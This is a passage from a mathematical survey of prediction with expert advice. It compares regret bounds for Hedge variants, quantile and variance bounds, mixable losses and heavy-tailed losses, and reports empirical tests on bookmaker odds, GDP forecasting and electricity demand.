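The same paper contains abNormal and FTRL-CARL, the single-regulariser method for contenders. Both follow from one regret bound. Leaving out start-up terms and taking $\eta_t=1/\sqrt t$, the regret of FTRL against q is at most about

$$\sqrt T\,F(q)+\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{1}{2\sqrt t}\big(A_t-F(w_t)\big).$$

Here $F(w)=\sum_i\pi_if(x_i)$ is the size of the penalty, and $A_t=\sum_i\pi_i/f''(x_i)$ measures how much noise changes the weights. Contenders have no prior, so every $\pi_i$ is 1 and $x_i$ is the weight.

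If $f\cdot f''=1$, then $A_t=F(w_t)$ and the sum vanishes, whatever weights the learner has used. Only the first term remains, and it depends on how far the comparison mixture $q$ is from the prior, as a quantile bound requires. For this term to be the square root of the relative entropy, $f$ must also grow no faster than $x\sqrt{\log x}$. Together the two requirements nearly determine the growth of $f$.

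If $f\cdot f''=-1$, then $f$ is negative and $A_t=-F(w_t)$. Both parts of the sum now equal $\sum_iw_i\sqrt{2\log(1/w_i)}$. Once the weight is on $N_0$ contenders, each part is at most $\sqrt{2\log N_0}$, so the total has the contender rate. In both cases, the condition only needs to hold approximately.

We can view abNormal and FTRL-CARL as using different learning rates for each expert. In abNormal, once an expert's weight w is well above its prior π, the weight responds to a new loss as if the learning rate were about $\eta_t\sqrt{2\log(w/\pi)}$. In FTRL-CARL the corresponding rate is $\eta_t\sqrt{2\log(1/w)}$. The rate in abNormal is therefore highest for experts who have gained the most weight relative to their prior, while the rate in FTRL-CARL is highest for experts with the least weight.

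The alternating-days example from the lower bound for Decreasing Hedge shows the effect. Two contenders alternate between losing 0 and 1, in opposite order, and everyone else always loses 1. Each contender soon has half the weight, so the rate in abNormal contains log(N/2), which grows with the number of useless experts, while the rate in FTRL-CARL contains log 2.

For NormalHedge, the useless experts each contribute 1 to the sum that determines the scale c. The contenders must bring the average up to e, so each has $R^2/2c\approx\log(0.86N)$. A small lead then changes the weights as a Hedge learning rate of $(2\log(0.86N)+1)/R$ would. Regret grows by an eighth of this rate per day, which gives

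$$R\approx\tfrac12\sqrt{T\,\big(2\log(0.86N)+1\big)}.$$

| Regret after 10,000 alternating days | 1,000 experts | 1,000,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing Hedge | 131 | 186 |
| NormalHedge | 190 | 266 |
| abNormal | 74 | 108 |

The same calculation gives 59 for FTRL-CARL in either pool. Negrea and colleagues do not list NormalHedge among the methods that share Hedge's weakness between the two extremes, but by this calculation it belongs there, because its regret grows with the logarithm of the size of the whole pool. In absolute terms abNormal does well here, and its dependence on N would matter only in much larger pools.

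### Quantiles and variance together

AdaHedge's bound of order $\sqrt{V\log N}$ replaces T with V, the total variance of the experts' losses under the learner's weights. Quantile bounds replace log N with log(1/ε). In 2016 Freund posed the open problem of whether one method could achieve both improvements, with regret of order $\sqrt{V\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for every ε, and conjectured that NormalHedge could.

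Marinov and Zimmert (2021) proved that no method can. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, explain the argument, which goes through a bandit problem, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes:

1. There are three actions. A simple policy always takes action 3, and k other policies take action 1 or 2 depending on the situation. Only by taking action 1 or 2 can the learner find out whether one of the k policies is better, and each such trial may cost something. Marinov and Zimmert prove that if a learner guarantees regret $U_1$ against the simple policy and $U_2$ against the best policy of all, the product $U_1U_2$ must be at least of order T log k.
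2. Now build a pool of 2k experts in which k are copies of the simple policy. A quantile bound with ε = 1/2 limits $U_1$, and one with ε = 1/(2k) limits $U_2$.
3. The learner tries an action at random in a fraction γ of the rounds, estimates the losses it did not see, and scales the estimates to lie between 0 and 1. Their total variance under the learner's weights is then at most γ²T. After undoing the scaling, the hoped-for bound would give $U_1$ of order $\gamma T+\sqrt T$ and $U_2$ of order $\gamma T+\sqrt{T\log k}$.
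4. Choose $\gamma=1/\sqrt T$ and log k of order $T^{1/3}$. The product $U_1U_2$ is then of order $T^{7/6}$, but it must be at least of order $T^{4/3}$, which is a contradiction.

Freund and colleagues get around this result by changing how the variance weights the experts. Their variant, NormalHedge.BH, gives an expert with positive regret x the potential $t^{-1/2}e^{x^2/2t}$. The number t is an internal clock, which need not match the number of rounds. New regrets push the total potential up, and the learner then moves the clock forward until the total is back at its starting value. The weights are again proportional to $xe^{x^2/2t}$. When each round changes the regrets only slightly, the clock advances by

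$$\sum_iq_i\,r_i^2,\qquad q_i\propto\Big(1+\frac{x_i^2}{t}\Big)e^{x_i^2/2t}.$$

The curvature of the potential determines the q-weights. For the leading experts, these weights are nearly proportional to the learner's weights. The learner gives no weight to experts who are behind it, but their q-weights are still positive.

With V now standing for the total of these q-weighted squares, and losses between 0 and 1, the regret for every ε and T is at most

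$$\sqrt{(t_0+2V)\big(\log(t_0+2V)+2\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)},\qquad t_0=512e^2\log N.$$

The term t0 is a burn-in that covers the error from taking steps of finite size, and it is about 26,000 in the running example. Freund and colleagues announce an improved bound of order $\sqrt{(V+\log N)\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ and a lower bound that matches it up to constants, but leave the proofs to the journal version. They also report that Luo and Zhang, in a private note of October 2026, showed that the improved bound fails for the old variance under the learner's own weights. The change of weights therefore matters, since adding log N alone does not make Freund's original conjecture true. It is not known whether the burn-in is necessary with the new weights.

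Luo makes a similar change to Squint. All experts share one V, which again uses curvature weights, but the learner evaluates them after the round instead of before it. The weights then depend on V and V on the weights, and a one-dimensional search finds the value that satisfies both. The proof is nearly the same as Squint's, and so is the bound:

$$\sqrt{2V}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log\frac{\frac12+\log(T+1)}{\varepsilon}}\right)+5\log\Big(1+\frac{1+2\log(T+1)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

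It has no burn-in that depends on N, but it adds a log log T term. The table shows both bounds for the top fifth of 1,000 experts after 10,000 rounds.

| V | NormalHedge.BH | Luo's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 592 | 23 |
| 100 | 594 | 76 |
| 2,500 | 650 | 291 |

The two methods produce different values of V on the same data, so the rows can't be compared directly. Ordinary Hedge with a known horizon guarantees regret of at most 115 here on any data. Luo's bound is lower only if V is below about 300, which means an average squared difference of less than 0.03 per round between the learner's loss and the experts'.

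### Numerical comparisons

Freund and colleagues compare NormalHedge.BH with Squint on a game of 60 rounds. For the first 20 rounds, expert 1 loses nothing and expert 2 loses 0.25 a round on average. After that, expert 2 loses nothing and expert 1 loses 1 every round. The pool contains either one copy of expert 1 or 100 copies. In both cases, NormalHedge.BH puts all its weight on expert 2 from round 27, and its regret stays below 1. With 100 copies, Squint stays with expert 1 for longer and has a much larger regret, because 99% of its starting weight is on those copies.

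The leading expert changes only once in this example, which suits a learner that moves quickly. Follow-the-leader would make the same choices here as NormalHedge.BH.

Three more simulations compare the old variance with the new one on runs of NormalHedge.BH. Each has 201 rounds and a group of 100 similar experts. Freund and colleagues also define a refined variance, which ignores an expert until its regret turns positive.

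| Data | Old variance | New variance | Refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts take turns to win, and 100 others match the learner | 49.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One expert always wins | 0.01 | 198 | 0.01 |
| 100 experts repeatedly fall behind the learner and catch up | 19.5 | 88 | 40 |

Neither the old nor the new variance is always smaller. The refined version never exceeds the new variance, but it can exceed the old one.

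The first row also shows the effect of the burn-in. By direct calculation, the learner's regret there is about 7, while $\sqrt{V\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ with the new variance and ε = 2/102 is 2. With 1,000 neutral experts instead of 100, the regret is about nine times that expression, and the ratio keeps growing as the pool grows. A bound without a burn-in term would therefore be false for a learner that starts counting rounds at t0. In all three simulations t0 is about 17,500, which makes the proven bound more than 400, twice the largest loss possible in 201 rounds.

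## Using these methods on real forecasts

In the results so far, the learner's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. That is exactly right for absolute error, the score in the rain example, and for a learner who copies one expert at random. But people usually judge probability forecasts by squared error or the logarithmic score. Under either score, a combined forecast does better than the experts do on average, and the difference is enough to remove $\sqrt T$ from the worst-case bound.

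### Constant regret under the logarithmic score

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that occurred loses −log p. Suppose the learner runs Hedge with a constant learning rate of 1 and forecasts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. As in the worst-case proof, let $W_t=\sum_i e^{-L_i(t)}$, which starts at N.

1. For each expert, $e^{-\ell_i(t)}$ is the probability that the expert gave to the outcome. The learner's own probability for it is therefore $\sum_i w_i(t)e^{-\ell_i(t)}$, which equals $W_t/W_{t-1}$.
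2. The learner's loss in round t is therefore exactly $\log W_{t-1}-\log W_t$.
3. Over all rounds the learner loses $\log N-\log W_T$. Since $W_T$ is at least $e^{-L^*}$, the regret is at most log N.

With 1,000 forecasters, the regret bound is 6.9 for any number of rounds. The worst-case proof allowed for a loss of up to η/8 per round from reacting to noise. This proof has no such term, so the learning rate doesn't need to decrease over time.

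If k experts tie for the best total, $W_T$ is at least $ke^{-L^*}$ and the bound falls to log(N/k), or 5.3 when five experts tie. With unequal starting weights, log N becomes log(1/w), where w is the best expert's starting weight.

### Mixable losses

The same proof works for any loss under which the learner can always find a forecast that, whatever the outcome, loses at most

$$-\frac1\eta\log\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_i}.$$

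Such a loss is called η-mixable. The expression is the mix loss from the section on combining learners, and the regret is at most log N/η for every T. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) states this theorem and its converse, that no learner can guarantee log N/η if the loss is not η-mixable. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with the broader result that only mixable losses allow constant regret.

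Squared error, $(p-y)^2$ with a forecast p between 0 and 1 and an outcome y of 0 or 1, is mixable. The simplest method forecasts with the weighted average of the experts' forecasts, which satisfies the mixability condition for η up to 1/2. At η = 1/2, the regret bound is 2 log N, or 13.8 for 1,000 experts. A loss for which the weighted average satisfies the condition is called exp-concave. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) describes exp-concavity as a special case of mixability, and a larger η as a sign of a more strongly curved loss.

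Vovk's aggregating algorithm does better by combining the forecasts differently. It computes the mix loss for a dry day, $g_0$, and for a wet day, $g_1$, and forecasts

$$p=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(g_0-g_1),$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. This works for η up to 2, so the bound is (log N)/2, or 3.5 for 1,000 forecasters. With k equally good experts it is log(N/k)/2.

In the three-expert example, the algorithm forecasts 0.553 on the first day and 0.517 on the second, and its total squared error is 0.467. The best expert, B, has a total squared error of 0.25, so the regret is 0.217, which is below the bound of 0.549.

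The coin-flip game shows why $\sqrt T$ drops out of the regret. Suppose rain is a fair coin flip and each forecaster says 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε at random every day. The luckiest forecaster gains about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2T\log N}$, but being ε away from 0.5 every day also adds ε²T to each forecaster's loss. A learner who always says 0.5 avoids this added loss. The learner's regret is largest when $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\log N/2T}$, where it equals the upper bound of (log N)/2. For 1,000 forecasters, the upper bound is about 3.5 and the normal approximation used earlier gives a regret of about 2.6, which leaves little room to improve the bound.

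Vovk and Zhdanov extended the algorithm to any finite number of outcomes and proved that no learner can have a smaller constant. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all outcomes. With two outcomes it is twice $(p-y)^2$, and the bound is log N.

Knowing which few experts are good helps much less here. A learner who knew the five contenders would have a regret bound of (log 5)/2 = 0.8, so the other 995 forecasters add only about 2.6 units of squared error to the bound for the whole game.

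Other parts of the theory also become easier:

- **Combining two learners.** The added regret is at most (log 2)/η, according to *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* (2018). For squared error this is 0.35, compared with 83 for the mixture of two learners over 10,000 rounds.
- **A best expert that changes.** Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, give the regret of Fixed-Share against the best sequence of experts with m switches as of order m log(NT) for mixable losses and $\sqrt{Tm\log(NT)}$ for bounded losses in general. With ten switches, 1,000 experts and 10,000 days, these are 161 and 1,270 before constants.
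- **Users with different scoring rules.** A weather service may not know how its customers score its forecasts. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) gives a single forecaster whose regret is of order $T^{1/3}(\log N)^{2/3}$, up to logarithms of T, for every mixable rule that rewards honest probabilities. After 10,000 days this is about 78 before constants. It is more than a learner with one known rule would pay, but less than $\sqrt{T\log N}$, which is 263.

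### When the square root returns

Constant regret requires a curved loss and a learner who can blend the forecasts. Several common situations lack one of these.

**Absolute error.** When the outcome is 0 or 1, a blended forecast's error equals the weighted average of the experts' errors, so blending gives no advantage. In the coin-flip game, every learner again has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

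**Right-or-wrong decisions.** Some users must make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to take an umbrella, and have no option in between. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares squared error with right-or-wrong loss when regret is measured against the best constant forecast instead of a pool of experts. Squared error allows regret of order $\log T$, while right-or-wrong loss leads to regret of order $\sqrt T$. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper's method achieves both rates at once by forecasting the past frequency of rain plus random noise whose variance shrinks like $1/t$. These variances add up to about $\log T$, so the noise adds only that much to regret under squared error. A user who acts whenever the noisy forecast exceeds 1/2 is in effect running a randomised version of Hedge.

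A manager who must follow a single forecaster each day cannot benefit from the curvature of squared error, so the earlier results on contenders and gaps apply in full.

Jun and Ohn describe a similar choice for experts who are uncertain. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models, one stating a 90% chance of rain and the other 10%, and it rains. The average of the two models' logarithmic losses is 1.20, but the loss of their averaged forecast, 50%, is 0.69. The regret bound is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ if the learner scores both the experts and itself by the average of the losses, and of order $\log N$ if it uses the loss of the averaged forecast.

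**Competing with the best mixture.** Under squared error, a fixed blend of forecasters can beat every one of them, and a learner may want to do as well as the best blend. The standard method replaces the squared error by its slope. If the learner forecasts p and a blend forecasts q, then

$$(p-y)^2-(q-y)^2\le 2(p-y)(p-q).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the blend's weights, so Hedge can treat $2(p-y)x_i$ as the loss of an expert who forecasts $x_i$. These losses differ by at most 2 on any one day, which doubles the usual bound. Other methods have regret of order N log T against the best blend, but with 1,000 experts this is smaller than Hedge's bound only after millions of rounds.

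| Score and comparison | Bound for 1,000 experts, 10,000 days |
|---|---|
| Squared error, Vovk's algorithm, best expert | 3.5 |
| Logarithmic score, best expert | 6.9 |
| Squared error, weighted average, best expert | 13.8 |
| Absolute error, best expert | 186 |
| Squared error, best mixture | 372 |

### Losses with no known bound

Nearly all the bounds above assume losses between 0 and 1. But squared errors of forecasts for electricity prices or share returns have no fixed upper limit, and a few extreme days can make up much of the total loss.

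AdaHedge and similar methods work without knowing the range of the losses in advance, but their regret bounds contain an extra term for the largest loss. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) shows that this term can be the largest part of the bound when the only assumption is that each squared loss has mean at most θ. For example, if each expert's daily loss is $\sqrt{NT}$ with probability 1/(NT) and 0 otherwise, the mean squared loss is 1, but the expected largest loss over the whole game is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{NT}$. In the running example that is about 1,600, while $\sqrt{\theta T\log N}$ is 263.

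Moulin and colleagues remove the extra term by handling each expert separately. When an expert's loss exceeds its previous maximum, their method updates the weights with a reduced loss. It also skips some updates. One of their algorithms has regret of order $\sqrt{\theta T\log N}$ without needing θ as an input. A second has a slightly worse worst-case bound, with log(NT) in place of log N, but its regret is of order θ log(NT)/Δ when one expert leads by a gap Δ.

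Squared error is harder to handle when the outcomes have no known bound. The constant-regret argument needs a learning rate below one over twice the largest squared error, so a single extreme outcome can force the rate so low that the regret bound is useless. One method for this case has regret of order $(Y^2+\sigma)\log(NT)$ if the forecasts lie between −Y and Y and the mean squared outcome is at most σ.

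In October 2026 Shibukawa and Ito, in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, weakened the assumption further. They require only that the mean of $|\ell|^{1+\epsilon}$ is at most θ for some ε between 0 and 1, and they prove that the minimax rate is

$$(\theta T)^{\frac1{1+\epsilon}}(\log N)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}}.$$

At ε = 1 this is $\sqrt{\theta T\log N}$. In the running example with θ = 1, it is about 880 at ε = 1/2, compared with 263 at ε = 1.

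Shibukawa and Ito's lower bound for the methods of Moulin and colleagues has an extra power of N when ε is below 1. These methods leave a rare, huge loss out of the weight update but still square it when estimating the typical size of the losses, and the inflated estimate makes all later updates too small. Shibukawa and Ito's algorithm instead adds min(x²/s, |x|) to the estimate, where s is the current scale, so a very large value counts only in proportion to its size. It reaches the minimax rate without knowing ε or θ.

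When a single best expert is ahead by Δ, the rate is $(\theta/\Delta)^{1/\epsilon}\log N$. For Δ = 0.1 and θ = 1, the rate rises from 69 at ε = 1 to 690 at ε = 1/2. Neither paper gives a rate for several contenders.

### Bookmakers as experts

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the aggregating algorithm on 6,473 English football matches from three seasons, with eight bookmakers as the experts. They turned each bookmaker's odds into probabilities by inverting the odds for a home win, a draw and an away win and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The guarantee limits the algorithm's regret to log 8 = 2.08 over all the matches. One bookmaker was clearly worse than the rest, but the best one kept changing, and the algorithm's total loss stayed close to that of whichever was best at the time. On 10,087 tennis matches with four bookmakers, the regret came close to the limit of log 4 = 1.39.

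Many matches take place at the same time, so a real forecaster could not update the weights after each one. When Vovk and Zhdanov held the weights fixed during simultaneous matches, the graphs looked the same.

*Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* also reports tests on football forecasts. A combination of Vovk's algorithm and an adaptive version of it finished with negative regret, which means its total loss was lower than any single bookmaker's.

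### Forecasting US growth with 1,000 networks

These pools were small, and most of their experts were good. Ballarin and colleagues tested a much larger pool in a study first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026. Each expert is an echo state network, a neural network with fixed random internal connections, so only the final linear layer needs fitting. The networks predict the next quarter's US GDP growth from 33 monthly and daily economic series.

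The networks were fitted to data from 1990 to 2007 and used to forecast the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019. Combining four types of network with four ways of building a pool gave 16 pools of 1,000 networks each. In the simplest pools, the networks differ only in their random connections. In the most varied, they also differ in how quickly the effect of past data fades and in the ridge penalty, which shrinks the fitted coefficients.

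The table shows the results for the most varied pools. Each figure is the mean squared error divided by that of always predicting the average growth rate from the fitting period. The ratio is 0.758 for a simple rule that predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth.

| Network type | Plain average | Weights from last 4 quarters | Follow-the-leader | Constant Hedge | Decreasing Hedge | AdaHedge |
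|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reservoir, 30 units | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.605 | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.568 |
| One reservoir, 120 units | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.579 | 0.603 | 0.578 | 0.528 |
| Two reservoirs, settings A | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.579 |
| Two reservoirs, settings B | 0.832 | 0.802 | 0.465 | 0.630 | 0.603 | 0.484 |

All three versions of Hedge beat the plain average in all 16 pools, and AdaHedge's error was 19% to 42% lower than the average's. Follow-the-leader beat the average in 14 pools and often had the lowest error. It did worse than the average in two of the four pools where only the ridge penalty and the random connections varied, with errors of 0.896 against 0.826 and 0.907 against 0.741.

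Weak networks hurt the plain average much more than the adaptive methods. In the varied pools, a fifth of the networks are penalized so strongly that their forecasts are close to zero. With the last network type, moving from the simplest pool to the most varied one raised the average's error from 0.730 to 0.832, while AdaHedge's error fell from 0.590 to 0.484 because the varied pool also contained better networks.

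Ballarin and colleagues set the constant learning rate, and the multiplier of the decreasing rate, to 10,000. A forecast that misses growth by one percentage point has a squared error of only 0.0001, so the textbook rates would have left the weights almost equal. AdaHedge and follow-the-leader don't need this adjustment, which is an advantage when nobody knows the scale of the errors.

The worst-case theory does not explain these gains. Even with losses scaled between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret bound for 48 rounds and 1,000 experts is 12.9, more than a quarter of the largest possible total loss.

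The evidence also comes from a single period of 48 quarters that begins with the financial crisis. Ballarin and colleagues redrew each pool of networks 100 times and compared the methods with the network that had done best in validation on pre-2008 data. Depending on the pool, follow-the-leader had a lower error than that network in 61% to 95% of the draws, and AdaHedge did in 50% to 100%. The results therefore don't come from one lucky draw of networks, but all the draws were tested on the same period.

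### When the plain average wins

In many applications the plain average beats more elaborate weights, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) points out that averaging is Hedge with a learning rate near zero. The puzzle is therefore why learning the weights sometimes does not help.

Averaging cancels independent errors, but not errors that the forecasters share. If five forecasters are each right on average and their errors are independent with equal variance, their average has a fifth of the variance of any one of them. A learner who moves towards the best of the five gives up this advantage. A regret bound against the best single expert doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't compare the learner with the average.

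Ballarin and colleagues simulated pools of 10 to 200 experts, each a regression on variables randomly selected from a set of 30. When each regression used five variables and the pool also contained one model with the true coefficients, the plain average's error was 47% to 52% higher than the best expert's, while the online methods' errors were within about 1% of the best expert's. Without that model, the plain average beat the best expert by 2% to 4% and AdaHedge beat it by 1% to 2%, while follow-the-leader was 3% to 4% worse.

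*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) predicts electricity demand from several weather forecasts, including those of Météo-France and ECMWF. Météo-France is more reliable in hot weather and ECMWF in cold weather, so both could be contenders in the sense used here. The study compares equal weights, fixed weights fitted on 2021 and 2022, and weights from Bernstein Online Aggregation, a relative of exponential weights that tunes its own learning rates. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, the three gave very similar results, and equal weights already brought most of the improvement. The forecasters chose the fixed weights, which were slightly better than equal ones and almost as simple. At shorter horizons, Météo-France was much better, and the fitted weights favoured it.

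*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) also runs Bernstein aggregation on electricity demand, along with Fixed-Share. But its pools have only a few experts, and it measures errors against a frozen base model, so it does not show whether learning beats averaging.

Epidemic forecasters have larger pools, whose members vary in skill. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collects predictions from many research teams in the United States. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes the two combinations the Hub publishes, a plain median of the eligible forecasts and a weighted median of forecasts from the teams with the best past scores. The plain median is not always the most accurate on a given date, but its performance is stable over time.

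*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) cites earlier work showing that equal weights can hurt when some models are poor, and adds that weights trained on past epidemics often adapt too slowly when the models' skill changes. *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* (2026) reviews evidence that weighted combinations often beat individual models, which is a weaker finding than beating the median.

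### Estimating the number of contenders and the gap

Ballarin and colleagues do not estimate N0 or the gap, which they note is generally unknown in applications. Many of their networks had similar errors, which suggests small gaps, but they point out that observed errors do not directly show the gap in expected loss.

In one of their pools, AdaHedge put more than 80% of its weight on five networks. This resembles the running example, but five is not an estimate of N0, because the weights reflect luck as well as skill and depend on the learning rate. A contender that happened to do badly in 2008 would have almost no weight.

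Measuring the gap directly would take far more data. By the Hoeffding argument used for follow-the-leader, a learner with $N = 1{,}000$ experts and $T$ rounds can reliably detect only gaps above about $\sqrt{2\log N/T}$. For 48 quarters this is 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting the running example's gap of 0.1 would take about 1,400 rounds, or 350 years of quarterly data. It would take fewer rounds if the losses varied little, but a forecaster with a short record must choose a method without knowing either number.
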